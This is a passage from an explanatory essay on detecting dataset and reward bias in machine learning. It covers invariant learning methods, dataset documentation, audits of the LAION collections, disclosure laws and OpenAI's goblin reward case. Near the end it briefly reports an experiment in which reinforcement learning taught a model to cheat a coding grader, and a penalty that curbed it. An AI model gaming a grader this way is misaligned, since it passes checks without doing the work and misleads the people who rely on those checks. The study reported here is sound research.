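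People know from experience with lakes and ducks that a lake doesn't make a bird a duck, but the theorem is about a method that has no such experience.

### One table, two processes

Lin and colleagues give the example of 10,000 hypothetical images of handwritten digits, each with a label Y of 0 or 1. Feature X1 is the digit's shape and X2 is its color, and each also takes the value 0 or 1.

| Which features equal the label | Probability | Images |
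|---|---|---|
| Both X1 (shape) and X2 (color) | 0.6375 | 6,375 |
| Only X1 (shape) | 0.1125 | 1,125 |
| Only X2 (color) | 0.2125 | 2,125 |
| Neither | 0.0375 | 375 |

Adding the rows shows that shape equals the label in 75% of the images and color in 85%.

Suppose shape is the real cause. Each image has a random shape, and the label matches it 75% of the time. Somebody then colors the image to match the label, 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in another. If the environments are the same size, color matches the label 85% of the time overall. Both features match the label in 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375 of the images, and only shape matches in 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125. The other two rows follow in the same way.

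Now suppose color is the real cause. Color is random, and the label matches it 85% of the time. Shape then matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other, or 75% overall. The four products are the same as before, so this process gives the same table.

A rule such as "trust the more accurate feature" would therefore be right if color is the cause and wrong if shape is. The two processes become easy to tell apart once somebody records which environment each image came from:

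| | Shape matches label | Color matches label |
|---|---|---|
| Shape is the cause | 75% and 75% | 80% and 90% |
| Color is the cause | 80% and 70% | 85% and 85% |

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) uses this difference. It looks for features that allow a single classifier to be the best possible one in every environment at once. In the form that Lin and colleagues use, training adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

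penalty = sum over environments of (loss of the shared classifier − loss of the best classifier for that environment)

If shape is the cause of the label, a classifier that uses color should rely on it more in the environment where color matches the label 90% of the time than in the one where it matches 80% of the time. A classifier shared between the two environments can't weight color differently in each, so it incurs a penalty if it uses color but not if it uses shape.

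### The experiment

Lin and colleagues turned both processes into real images. For the version in which shape is the cause, they used CMNIST, a set of red and green digits that *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced. For the version in which color is the cause, they built MCOLOR. In the test images, the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time, so a classifier that relied on it would do far worse than guessing.

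| Method | Environments supplied | CMNIST test accuracy | MCOLOR test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the real feature only | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |

EIIL, from *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020), infers the environments from the data. It trains an ordinary model, splits the data so that the model's behavior varies as much as possible across the split, and then looks for features that stay stable across it. On CMNIST, the ordinary model learns color, so EIIL discards color and matches IRM. On MCOLOR, the ordinary model also learns color and EIIL again discards it, but accuracy drops to 17.8%, much lower than with ordinary training.

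Accuracy on the training data did not reveal this. EIIL scored 72.5% on one training set and 74.0% on the other, Learning from Failure 76.7% and 76.6%, and ordinary training 86.4% and 86.3%. Given the theorem, such close scores are expected, because without the environments the two training sets are statistically the same.

The poor result for Learning from Failure on CMNIST is harder to explain, because color is the bias there and is easier to learn, as the method assumes. Label noise may be the reason. In the images that Nam and colleagues used, the label was always the true digit, but in CMNIST a quarter of the labels disagree with the digit's shape. A method that concentrates on difficult images will concentrate partly on these mislabeled ones.

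IRM may not always do well in both columns either. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports failures of IRM's usual practical version on colored digits, most clearly when color was the invariant feature.

### Time and place as a substitute for labels

The theorem applies only when the curator has nothing but pictures and labels. A curator may know more, because photographs often come with a date and a location, and hospital scans with the name of the hospital. ZIN, the method Lin and colleagues propose, uses such side information to split the data into environments. It searches for the split that makes the model's current features look least stable, while training the model to use features that remain stable even under that split.

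They prove that, under some technical assumptions, two conditions are necessary and sufficient for this to work. Here Z is the side information, ρ(Z) is a way of splitting the data by it, and H(Y | …) is the uncertainty that remains about the label Y once whatever follows the bar is known.

- For every split, H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v). To someone who knows the real features, the side information must add nothing about the label.
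- For each spurious feature, some split makes H(Y | X_s) − H(Y | X_s, ρ(Z)) at least as large as a fixed positive number. The link between that feature and the label must change with the side information.

For bird photographs, the date would meet the second condition if the lake dried up every summer, because ducks would then appear on land. The date could break the first condition if the ducks migrated, because it would then be a clue to the species. The curator doesn't have to know that backgrounds are the problem, but does need some idea of how dates relate to birds. A curator can't get around the theorem by deriving Z from the pictures and their labels, because that breaks the first condition.

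In a simulation where a spurious link weakened over time, ZIN used only the time of each example and got 85.4% right in its worst test environment. IRM, which was given the true environments, got 85.5%, while ordinary training got 57.3% and EIIL got 16.8%.

Results on real data were less dramatic but mostly favorable. One task was to classify land cover from satellite data, with training data from outside Africa and test data from Africa. Ordinary training scored 58.3%. ZIN scored 66.1% when it used latitude and longitude, and 62.5% when it used climate. The smaller gain with climate is probably because climate directly helps predict what grows in a place, which breaks the first condition.

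Another task was to recognize smiles in CelebA photographs, in a sample where smiling correlated with gender. ZIN received other annotations, such as whether the person looked young or wore glasses, but not gender. With one annotation, its worst-case accuracy was 47.6%, the same as with ordinary training. With seven, it was 67.3%, while IRM with gender labels reached 75%. Side information helped here, but annotating seven features per face takes a lot of work unless the annotations already exist, so it wouldn't always take less work than labeling the bias itself.

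The environments also have to differ enough. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure their difference with a number γ, which is zero if the spurious features behave the same way everywhere. At γ = 0, even unlimited data may not reveal which features are invariant. In one simplified setting, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

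k(d − k) ÷ (E × γ²)

where d is the number of dimensions in the data, k the number that are invariant and E the number of environments. Doubling the number of environments halves what each must supply, so the total stays the same. Doubling the difference between them cuts the total to a quarter. A curator with a fixed budget would usually do better to find a few very different hospitals than many similar ones.

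*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) finds a related weakness in the practical version of IRM, which may accept spurious features as invariant if the training environments are very similar. Zhou and colleagues add that even good environments may not be enough. If a certain search problem is as hard as they assume, some datasets contain enough information to identify the invariant feature, but no fast algorithm can find it.

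### How often real biases fit the assumptions

A defender of label-free methods could accept the theorem but argue that real biases are rarely as awkward as MCOLOR. Delzer and Bender list well-known examples of shortcuts, including detectors that relied on a copyright tag for horses, snow for wolves, and marks identifying the hospital for pneumonia. These cues all seem easier to recognize than the animal or the disease. Lin and colleagues themselves suggest that label-free methods have done well because their assumptions suited the data. EIIL reached 64.8% on the land-cover task without side information.

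The reply is probably right about many visible shortcuts. But somebody had to notice the famous examples, and people are more likely to notice a bias that is easy to see. On the smile task, EIIL's worst-case accuracy was only about three points higher than ordinary training's, and Learning from Failure's was about three points lower.

Research has also concentrated on biases that people already know about. *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks* (Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) examines 415 papers and counts 246 on a model's reliance on a known and labeled attribute, 8 on a known attribute without labels, and 30 on an unknown one. Even methods for unknown biases mostly have to be tested on datasets like Waterbirds, whose bias is well known in the field.

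### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods have reduced the need for labels, but most still use them to choose settings. In *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning*, Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2025) provide an unusually clear test because they ran the same method with three amounts of information. The method compares a biased batch of examples with a less biased one and pushes training further in the direction that separates them. Without labels for the training set, it builds the less biased batch from examples on which an ordinary model has low confidence. The table gives worst-group accuracy, including on CivilComments, a set of online comments in which toxicity correlates with mentions of particular demographic groups.

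| Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and validation | 90.2% | 92.0% | 74.7% |
| Validation only | 90.2% | 86.3% | 71.0% |
| None | 89.9% | 74.2% | 63.1% |

Without labels, the new method did no better on CivilComments than ordinary training, which scored 63.2%. Waterbirds is only an apparent exception because its validation set, as Asaad and colleagues explain, contains equal numbers of each background for each type of bird. Someone who knew about the bias balanced that set, so a method that uses it benefits from their knowledge even without seeing a label. CelebA's validation set is not balanced in this way.

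*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes perhaps the best case for doing without labels. Its method locates each image in a trained network's internal representation. A waterbird on land tends to fall closer to the average landbird than to the average waterbird, which marks it as an exception. The method then gives the exceptions and the typical images equal weight, learns to remove whatever separates them, and retrains the final classifier. It reached 91.1% on Waterbirds and 84.3% on CelebA. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, it raised worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 70.2%, compared with 74.5% for group DRO with full labels.

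Their substitute assumption is that the spurious feature is strong. In their simplified model, this means

(2ρ − 1) × B² > 1

where ρ is the share of examples that follow the bias and B is the strength of the spurious feature relative to the real one. If 95% of examples follow the bias, B has to exceed about 1.05. If only 75% do, it has to exceed about 1.41. Li and colleagues accept that the method may not work on weaker biases.

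They also criticize methods that assume the simpler feature is the bias, because these methods fail when the task changes from naming digits to naming colors. When they swapped the task and the bias on CelebA, their method improved worst-group accuracy from 90.6% to 92.4%. This is encouraging, but ordinary training already did well there, so the test was much easier than MCOLOR. The theorem still applies to any method that learns only from pictures and labels.

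Their Waterbirds score also needs caution because the method learns its correction from that balanced validation set. Their comparison lists Just Train Twice as using no validation labels but gives its score as 86.7%, which it reached with those labels. Liu and colleagues had measured 62.5% without them. A curator choosing a method from such a table could easily conclude that labels no longer matter.

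*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) states more explicitly that all the methods it compares ultimately rely on group information to select the final model. *SAGE* (September 2026) still sorts methods by whether they use labels in training and validation, in validation only, or not at all. Among the earlier methods it lists, the best on Waterbirds uses validation labels and scores 92.9%, while DISC, which uses no labels, scores 88.7%. On another dataset, MetaShift, DISC is slightly ahead, 73.5% to 72.8%, but the difference is within the margin of error.

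Labels don't always solve the tuning problem. Delzer and Bender tested five correction methods under conditions closer to a hospital's, with little data and a very strong spurious correlation. The validation sets had so few examples from the smallest groups that comparing settings became unreliable. Software for finding the groups automatically also performed poorly.

The most consistent method in the tests, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, needs no group labels from the curator. Instead, software alters a picture just enough to change the model's answer, and an expert decides whether the correct answer has changed too. If the model now detects a smile because a watermark has become darker, the expert says that the person still isn't smiling, and the altered picture is added to the training data with its original label. This can work even if the original data contain no exceptions to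 the bias.

The expert only has to recognize a smile and doesn't have to suspect watermarks in advance. This is much easier for a curator than listing biases, but like a clean reference sample, this method can't remove a prejudice that the expert shares.

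## Dataset cards and outside audits of training data

A method like ZIN, which uses the date or place of each photograph, works only if somebody recorded those details. People who collect data usually know much that the data don't show, and the standard way to pass this on is a written description that accompanies the dataset. The people who write it can include only what they know or look for. Outsiders who examined the same data have sometimes found much more, but they too needed some prior knowledge.

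### The questions on a datasheet

Electronics manufacturers supply every component with a datasheet of its operating characteristics and test results. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed doing the same for training data. A dataset's creators answer more than 50 questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labeled the data, and how others should use it. A dataset card is usually a shorter document of the same kind, posted on the dataset's download page.

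Few of the questions mention bias, but several could help uncover one. Suppose the delivery company with the biased hiring archive had filled in a datasheet. While answering the question about who collected the data and what they earned, the curator might have found the old invoice from the agency that rated applications in a hurry. A question about sampling might have led to the clerk who threw away most of the low-rated files. The curator could have answered both questions without suspecting any bias.

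The most direct question is whether anything about the data could lead to unfair treatment of individuals or groups. A curator who doesn't know that the recruiters disliked career gaps can only answer "not that we know of". The same answer would be correct for a clean dataset, so a reader can't tell from it whether the data is biased.

A curator who suspects a bias may still be unable to check for it. Gebru and colleagues point out that finding a bias often requires demographic labels for each person, which the curator may not have, partly because of privacy rules. A curator who assembles a dataset from websites usually has no way to ask the people in it for this information. Gebru and colleagues therefore don't intend a datasheet as proof of what a dataset contains.

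### Whether the questions prompt curators to look

Gebru and colleagues mainly want a datasheet to make curators think, whereas this criticism treats it as a record of what curators already know. They recommend reading all the questions before collecting any data, while the plan is still easy to change. A curator who has to report how many women are in a dataset must first count them, and may be surprised by the number. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating the process because software that filled in the answers would let curators skip this reflection.

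Writing a datasheet could plausibly teach its author something about the dataset, but the evidence is thin. In the best-known experiment, described in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) gave engineers an unfamiliar face-recognition dataset and asked them to think aloud as they worked. Those who also received a datasheet noticed ethical problems earlier and more often. This suggests that documentation passes on what its author knew, but because the engineers read a completed datasheet, the experiment did not test whether writing one teaches the author anything.

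The closest evidence on the people who write dataset documentation is less encouraging. For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, Heger and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners at a large technology company and had them answer datasheet questions. The participants did not connect the questions with the ethical concerns behind them. *Right the docs* (2023), a study of voice datasets, cites the same researchers' conclusion that documentation practices are "largely ad-hoc and myopic in nature". Interviews with 14 people at one company are not conclusive, but they show that a curator can answer the questions without looking for a bias.

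Curators may also know about a problem and leave it out of their documentation. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied a form with 23 open questions that American local governments use when they buy AI systems. They read 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people who write or use them. Governments wanted help judging risks, but vendors often treated the form as marketing and had reasons to disclose little because they worried about lawsuits and competitors. With these incentives, a form can be least informative when the person completing it is fully aware of the bias.

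Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, that datasheets describe a dataset without measuring its quality. They want reviewers to score datasets against fixed criteria, with language models doing some of the scoring. This would probably expose vague or missing answers, but it would be less likely to expose a prejudice that all the annotators shared, because their work could meet every criterion for careful labeling.

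### How people fill in dataset cards

Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, provides a dataset card template with five main sections. One of them, "Considerations for Using the Data", covers social impact, known biases and other limitations. Two studies of these cards used data from 2022 and 2023, when the number of datasets was doubling about every 18 weeks, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

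Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) found in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* that only 7,433 of 24,065 datasets had a card with any text, but those datasets accounted for 95% of downloads. Among datasets with cards, 86% of the 100 most downloaded had something in every main section, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded.

The popular cards covered format in much more detail than bias. The description of the dataset took up 36.2% of their text and its structure another 33.6%. The section on considerations, which covers what might be wrong with the dataset, took up 2.1%, or about 21 words in a 1,000-word card.

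Length is a crude measure, since 21 words can be enough for an important warning. Yang and colleagues also looked at what people wrote in this section. Some cards reported that fewer women than men had recorded speech, or that choosing posts by keyword had skewed the selection. Curators can discover the first problem by counting and the second by thinking about their own procedure. Another card warned that the social biases of its period might appear in the data, which would be true of almost any old text.

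In *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023), Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues report on a random sample of 321 cards, read by two researchers. This sample is a better guide to the typical card of that time than the top 100 are. While 68% of the cards had some content in the description section, only 17% had any on how the dataset came about and 9% on considerations for use. Information on the curators appeared in 21% and on the annotators in 12%, so a user who suspected a bias often could not learn from the card whose judgment the labels reflected.

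Hugging Face's template may have made the problem worse by putting social impact, biases and limitations together in one section, which was the section people neglected most. When Gebru and colleagues tested their datasheet questions on product teams, the teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions grouped in a single block, so the researchers spread those questions through the datasheet.

A good dataset card is little help to someone who has a finished model and can't find out which datasets went into it. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked all 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face in August 2025 and found that the site's metadata listed training datasets for 136,890 of them (7.1%). That figure somewhat overstates the secrecy, because developers can name the data in a paper instead. Many models are also modified versions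 of others, and the metadata listed the original model for 29.6%. But someone relying on the metadata usually couldn't have traced a model back to a dataset card.

Newer models aren't always better documented. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, scored the documentation of 41 openly available models against 24 criteria for disclosure about pre-training. In 24 comparisons between successive releases, the score fell 11 times and rose 6 times. Meta's report on the first Llama, for example, listed named data sources and how much data came from each, but the reports on later versions had no equivalent list.

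Only two of the 41 models met the criterion for reporting the mix of languages in the training data. None of the 14 models whose developers had also released data and code met it, but outsiders could measure the mix for those models themselves.

### A well-documented dataset with unreliable labels

Thorough documentation can mislead a reader who treats it as a sign of quality. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, examined datasets for training or testing models to handle hate speech and other harmful content. They assessed each dataset separately for Hausa, Swahili and French, which gave them 25 language portions to compare.

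XTREMESPEECH was among the most careful datasets in their audit. Its creators recruited local fact-checkers as annotators and published a full data statement, which is similar to a datasheet but focuses on language and annotators. The annotators judged whether each passage was derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous. In the Kenyan portion, their agreement was only 0.13 on the kappa scale.

Kappa measures how much more often annotators agree than they would by chance:

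κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two annotators label 1,000 passages and, given how often each uses each category, would agree on 400 by chance. If they actually agree on 478, kappa is (0.478 − 0.4) ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 0.13. The two researchers who coded the 321 dataset cards reached a kappa of 0.91.

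A model trained on labels like these would partly learn the judgments of whichever annotator happened to read each passage. The XTREMESPEECH paper reports and discusses the low figure, but a developer who looked only at the use of local experts and the full data statement would expect much better labels. They might also count the Kenyan portion as Swahili data, although only about 8% of it is purely in Swahili.

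Onuoha and colleagues blame the categories rather than the annotators. They argue that the researchers designed the scale to compare countries, and that its boundaries may not match the distinctions people in Kenya make. Agreement was higher in datasets where researchers from the language community had designed the categories. AfriHate, for example, reached 0.75 for Hausa and 0.55 for Swahili.

They may be right, but the datasets differ in their texts as well as their categories, and comparing kappa across them is risky because chance agreement is high when one category is very common. Two annotators who each put 94% of passages in the same category would agree about 89% of the time by chance, so even 90% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.11. The plain agreement rates would help show how much of the problem comes from the categories.

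A high kappa would not rule out a shared prejudice either, since the delivery company's recruiters might have agreed almost perfectly. Only 6 of the 25 language portions had their own published agreement figure. In at least one case, the creators had limited repeat labeling so that annotators would not have to read more abuse than necessary.

Other gaps were just as hard to see in a summary of a whole dataset. The creators of UbuntuGuard, which covers ten African languages, set a minimum translation-quality score of 70. Its Swahili policy documents scored 93.3. Its Hausa documents scored 66.4, below the minimum, but the creators released both sets. TukaBench's paper describes 986 Hausa prompts, but the download contained 300. Researchers also reuse a set of social-media posts for safety work, although its creators had deleted offensive posts. Those deletions removed much of what a hate-speech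 detector would need to learn.

Onuoha and colleagues could find these problems without suspecting any particular bias because they applied the same 31 headings to each language and compared what the creators had written with the tables in their papers and the files they had released. One person made each assessment, so another auditor might rate some of the gaps differently. This kind of audit works well for finding missing files and weak evidence, but finding a stereotype in the examples themselves takes someone who knows what to look for.

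### The LAION image collections

Outsiders have audited several kinds of training data, including the preference data that developers use to shape chatbots, but the LAION image datasets are an especially instructive case. LAION is a German nonprofit that publishes free datasets for AI research. In 2021 it released LAION-400M, which pairs links to about 400 million web images with the text that websites had attached to them, far too many pairs for anyone to check by hand.

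LAION's curators relied on automatic filters. They removed tiny images and very short captions, then used CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text fits an image, to drop every pair that scored below 0.3. They also used CLIP to look for illegal content and to tag images that were probably sexual. They acknowledged the limits of this process and described their collections as uncurated and intended for research. The curators knew that the web contains a lot of objectionable material, but not which of their links led to it.

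Within months, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) showed in *Multimodal Datasets* how much the filters had missed. Using a search page for the collection, they found that ordinary words connected with women or particular ethnic groups brought up pornographic images. They also found depictions of rape, racist slurs and demeaning stereotypes.

This audit needed no labels or list of bad images, but it did require a searchable copy of the data. The auditors also had to know which innocent words to search for, which takes some knowledge of how pornographic websites describe women from different groups. Because they chose the searches most likely to reveal a problem, their results could show that it existed but not how common it was.

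They also found a bias in one of the filters. CLIP gave a photograph of the astronaut Eileen Collins a higher score for a caption about a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit than for one about an astronaut. A filter that uses CLIP scores to keep the best-matching captions could therefore favor stereotyped ones. LAION's curators had described this filter accurately, but readers would have had to test CLIP to learn that the filter might do this.

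In 2022 LAION released LAION-5B, with 5.85 billion pairs, better tools for tagging sexual images, and a datasheet. For *Into the LAION's Den* (2023), Birhane and a different group of colleagues ran a hate-speech classifier on samples of captions from LAION-400M and from the English part of LAION-5B, which has about two billion pairs. The rate of hateful text was nearly 12% higher in the LAION-5B samples. They also found that removing images with high scores for sexual content left some hateful captions in place, as one would expect, since a hateful caption can accompany a harmless image.

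Unlike the searches, this second audit could measure how common the problem was. But it relied on the definition of hate that the classifier's makers had built in, so it probably would not have counted a stereotype expressed in polite language.

The most serious discovery came in December 2023, when David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. Researchers can't browse a collection for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), because possessing it is a crime in most countries. Thiel first used LAION's own safety scores to narrow billions of links to the most suspicious ones. He then used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft system, to compare digital fingerprints of those images with fingerprints of abuse images already known to the authorities.

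Fingerprints can only match known images or slightly altered copies of them. To find others, Thiel looked for images whose CLIP representations were similar to those of the confirmed matches, and had child-protection specialists check the candidates. He identified 3,226 suspected cases, of which outside organizations confirmed 1,008. The true number may well be higher, since many links no longer worked and the search began with images that LAION's software had rated unsafe.

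LAION's curators knew that such material might be present and had tried to filter it out, but they had no way to recognize individual examples. Other organizations could do this using fingerprint lists that they don't publish. A more detailed datasheet would not have given the curators this ability, but working with those organizations before the release could have, at least for known images.

LAION took its collections offline in December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. To clean the data, LAION compared it with lists from child-protection organizations and removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 confirmed ones. This was a clear improvement, but it did not affect copies that people had already downloaded or models they had already trained. Checking against lists of illegal images also could not remove captions that demean women, which are legal and far more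 numerous.

People looking at pictures can find problems that all of these tools would miss. In June 2024, Human Rights Watch reported that it had found 170 photographs of Brazilian children in LAION-5B, some with names or other identifying details, after reviewing fewer than 6,000 images, less than 0.0001% of the collection. Nothing in the photographs was illegal or sexual, so they fell outside what a safety filter is meant to remove. The reviewers recognized the problem because they were thinking about children's privacy.

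### Disclosure laws

Lawmakers have begun to require some of this work. Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, including software for ranking job applicants. Companies that develop these systems must examine their data for biases likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures to prevent and reduce any they find. This goes further than a dataset card, because a curator can't comply just by writing down what they already know, but it doesn't ensure that they will think of the right bias.

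The same article deals with the missing demographic labels that Gebru and colleagues described. European privacy law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, health and sexual orientation, so a company may be unable to check whether its model treats ethnic groups differently. Article 10(5) lets companies use such data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems, but only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. The company must also secure the data, control who has access, keep it from other parties, delete it once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends, and record why it was needed.

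Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties were to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and no later than August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also proposed moving the permission for sensitive data to a new article that would also cover other AI systems. The dates and wording in the 2024 text may therefore be out of date.

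California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size, any personal or copyrighted material, and how they cleaned it. The law doesn't directly require them to disclose bias, although some supporters backed the bill partly because of concerns about bias. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers also weakened the bill by requiring only a "high-level summary" instead of a description, after opponents raised concerns about trade secrets.

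Shen and colleagues argue that disclosure laws like these rest on three fallacies. The first is that the disclosures a law requires will be enough to achieve its purpose. To judge whether training data represent the public fairly, for instance, an auditor needs the data or a large random sample of them, and neither law gives the public that. OpenAI's summary under AB 2013 mentions publicly available data, data from partners, data from users and trainers, and synthetic data, which is too little detail for anyone to find a stereotype.

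The second fallacy is assuming that companies will comply, and be truthful, because the law requires it. AB 2013 doesn't name an enforcement agency, and Shen and colleagues expect it to be enforced under a general consumer law with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Fines for breaking the EU Act's transparency rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Even a willing regulator would struggle to check a summary without access to the data. Shen and colleagues compare these summaries with American food labels, which have had decades of official oversight. In random samples from 1994, the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content.

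The third is that accurate information will change what companies do. Customers may not understand it, or may have no better product to switch to. Companies can also respond in ways that lawmakers didn't intend. After the United States began requiring sesame labels for people with allergies, more products listed sesame as an ingredient, because a company was less likely to face a penalty for reporting too much sesame than too little. An AI developer could similarly list thousands of data sources, or warn that its data may contain every kind of bias, without changing the data.

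Shen and colleagues' argument is stronger against vague summaries than against a duty to examine data, because that duty at least requires somebody to look. They also point out, against both, that a developer can correct for unbalanced data during training, for example by giving more weight to examples from a small group, and that a model trained on balanced data can still be biased. Checking whether a model treats people fairly therefore requires testing the model as well as its data.

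## Human feedback and rewards that favor something nobody intended

Even complete documentation of a chatbot's training text would leave out a major influence on its behavior, the scoring of its answers in later training. Developers collect preference data, which records which of two answers to the same prompt a rater preferred. They often use this data to train a reward model, a program that predicts how much a rater would like a new answer. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to raise that predicted score, usually along with several other scores, each called a reward signal. If a reward signal is slightly higher for answers with some irrelevant feature, the chatbot will probably learn to produce that feature more often, even if nobody wanted or noticed it.

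### The goblins at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a silly but unusually well-documented example. The company's models began putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors, and employees gradually traced the habit to its source.

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI started checking the model's answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. OpenAI now knew of a symptom, but the increases did not seem especially alarming.

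GPT-5.4 mentioned creatures even more often, and a second analysis found that mentions of goblins were concentrated in responses from "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy's system prompt (a standing instruction) told the model to be a playful mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so its average response contained about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as the average response elsewhere in ChatGPT.

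To find the cause, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward signal that stood out was one OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, it tended to give higher scores to the answers containing these words. That percentage measures how consistent the tendency was, but not how large. The comparison also doesn't show whether the words themselves raised the scores, because the answers containing them may have been more playful in other ways too. Removing the word from an answer and scoring it again would test this more directly.

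Each stage of knowledge allowed a different remedy.

| What OpenAI knew | Remedy this allowed | What the remedy could not fix |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom: too many goblins | An instruction in the prompt to avoid them | The habit itself, which stays in the model's weights |
| Location: the Nerdy personality | Retiring the personality | Goblins in everyone else's answers |
| Cause: a reward that favored creature words | Removing the reward and filtering the training data | Models that had already learned the habit |

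The instruction required the least knowledge of the remedies, but OpenAI applied it last. It had already retired Nerdy in March 2026, and it had removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and employees who tried it in Codex noticed the goblins immediately. By then OpenAI knew exactly what the bias was and where it came from, but the quick remedy for a model it had already trained was still an instruction.

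The instruction did benefit from the investigation, though. According to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*, it banned goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI identified the last four as tics when it investigated further, so an instruction written in November might have covered only the first two. The investigation also found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate, so a filter for every suspicious animal would have removed good data.

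### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but goblins also appeared in answers without the prompt. When employees tracked both conditions during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each, though they were much rarer without the prompt. The same weights produce the answers in both conditions, so a change that training makes for one can affect the other.

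The habit also spread through reused answers. Developers often fine-tune a model on answers that an earlier model wrote. Some of the playful answers that earned high rewards mentioned goblins, and a model fine-tuned on such answers learns the word as part of a normal good answer. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. OpenAI did not report how much of the spread came from reused answers.

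Later experiments suggest when such a habit will stay where it started. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned small open models on answers that always included the word "goblin", using a different system prompt for each model. They then tested each model under the other prompts and calculated:

narrowness = goblin rate under the training prompt − average goblin rate under the other prompts

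After training under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B used the word in 56.0% of its answers under that prompt and 39.4% under the others, a narrowness of 16.6 points. Training under a prompt called Playful Mentor gave a narrowness of 61.9 points, so the habit stayed mostly confined to the training prompt.

Their explanation is that a model's default persona, the way it behaves without special instructions, also influences how it behaves under other prompts. If the training prompt produces behavior close to the default, training changes the default too. Across 120 fine-tuned models, covering goblins and three other behaviors, habits were narrower when the training prompt's internal representation was further from the default. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

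OpenAI's case seems not to fit, because the Nerdy prompt also described a playful mentor and the habit still spread beyond it. But Zhao and colleagues also found that once a model had learned to say "goblin" without any system prompt, the effect of further goblin training under other prompts spread almost completely, and narrowness fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. Goblins in OpenAI's general fine-tuning data could have had a similar effect, though this is a guess, since OpenAI's models are presumably far larger and first learned the habit through rewards instead of examples.

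The same experiments tested a defense that doesn't require anyone to name the habit. During training, it penalizes the model for drifting from the original model's answers under the default prompt. With this penalty, Qwen3-4B said "goblin" in 4.5% of answers under other prompts, down from 39.4%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly. In a separate test, reinforcement learning taught the model to cheat an automatic grader on 42% to 55% of coding problems, depending on the prompt. The penalty cut this to at most 0.2%, while inoculation prompting, which asks for the cheating during training, left it between 23% and 45%.

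The penalty relies instead on the original model's ordinary behavior being acceptable. If a company starts from a model that already talks about goblins, the penalty will help preserve that behavior.

### The GPT-4o rollback

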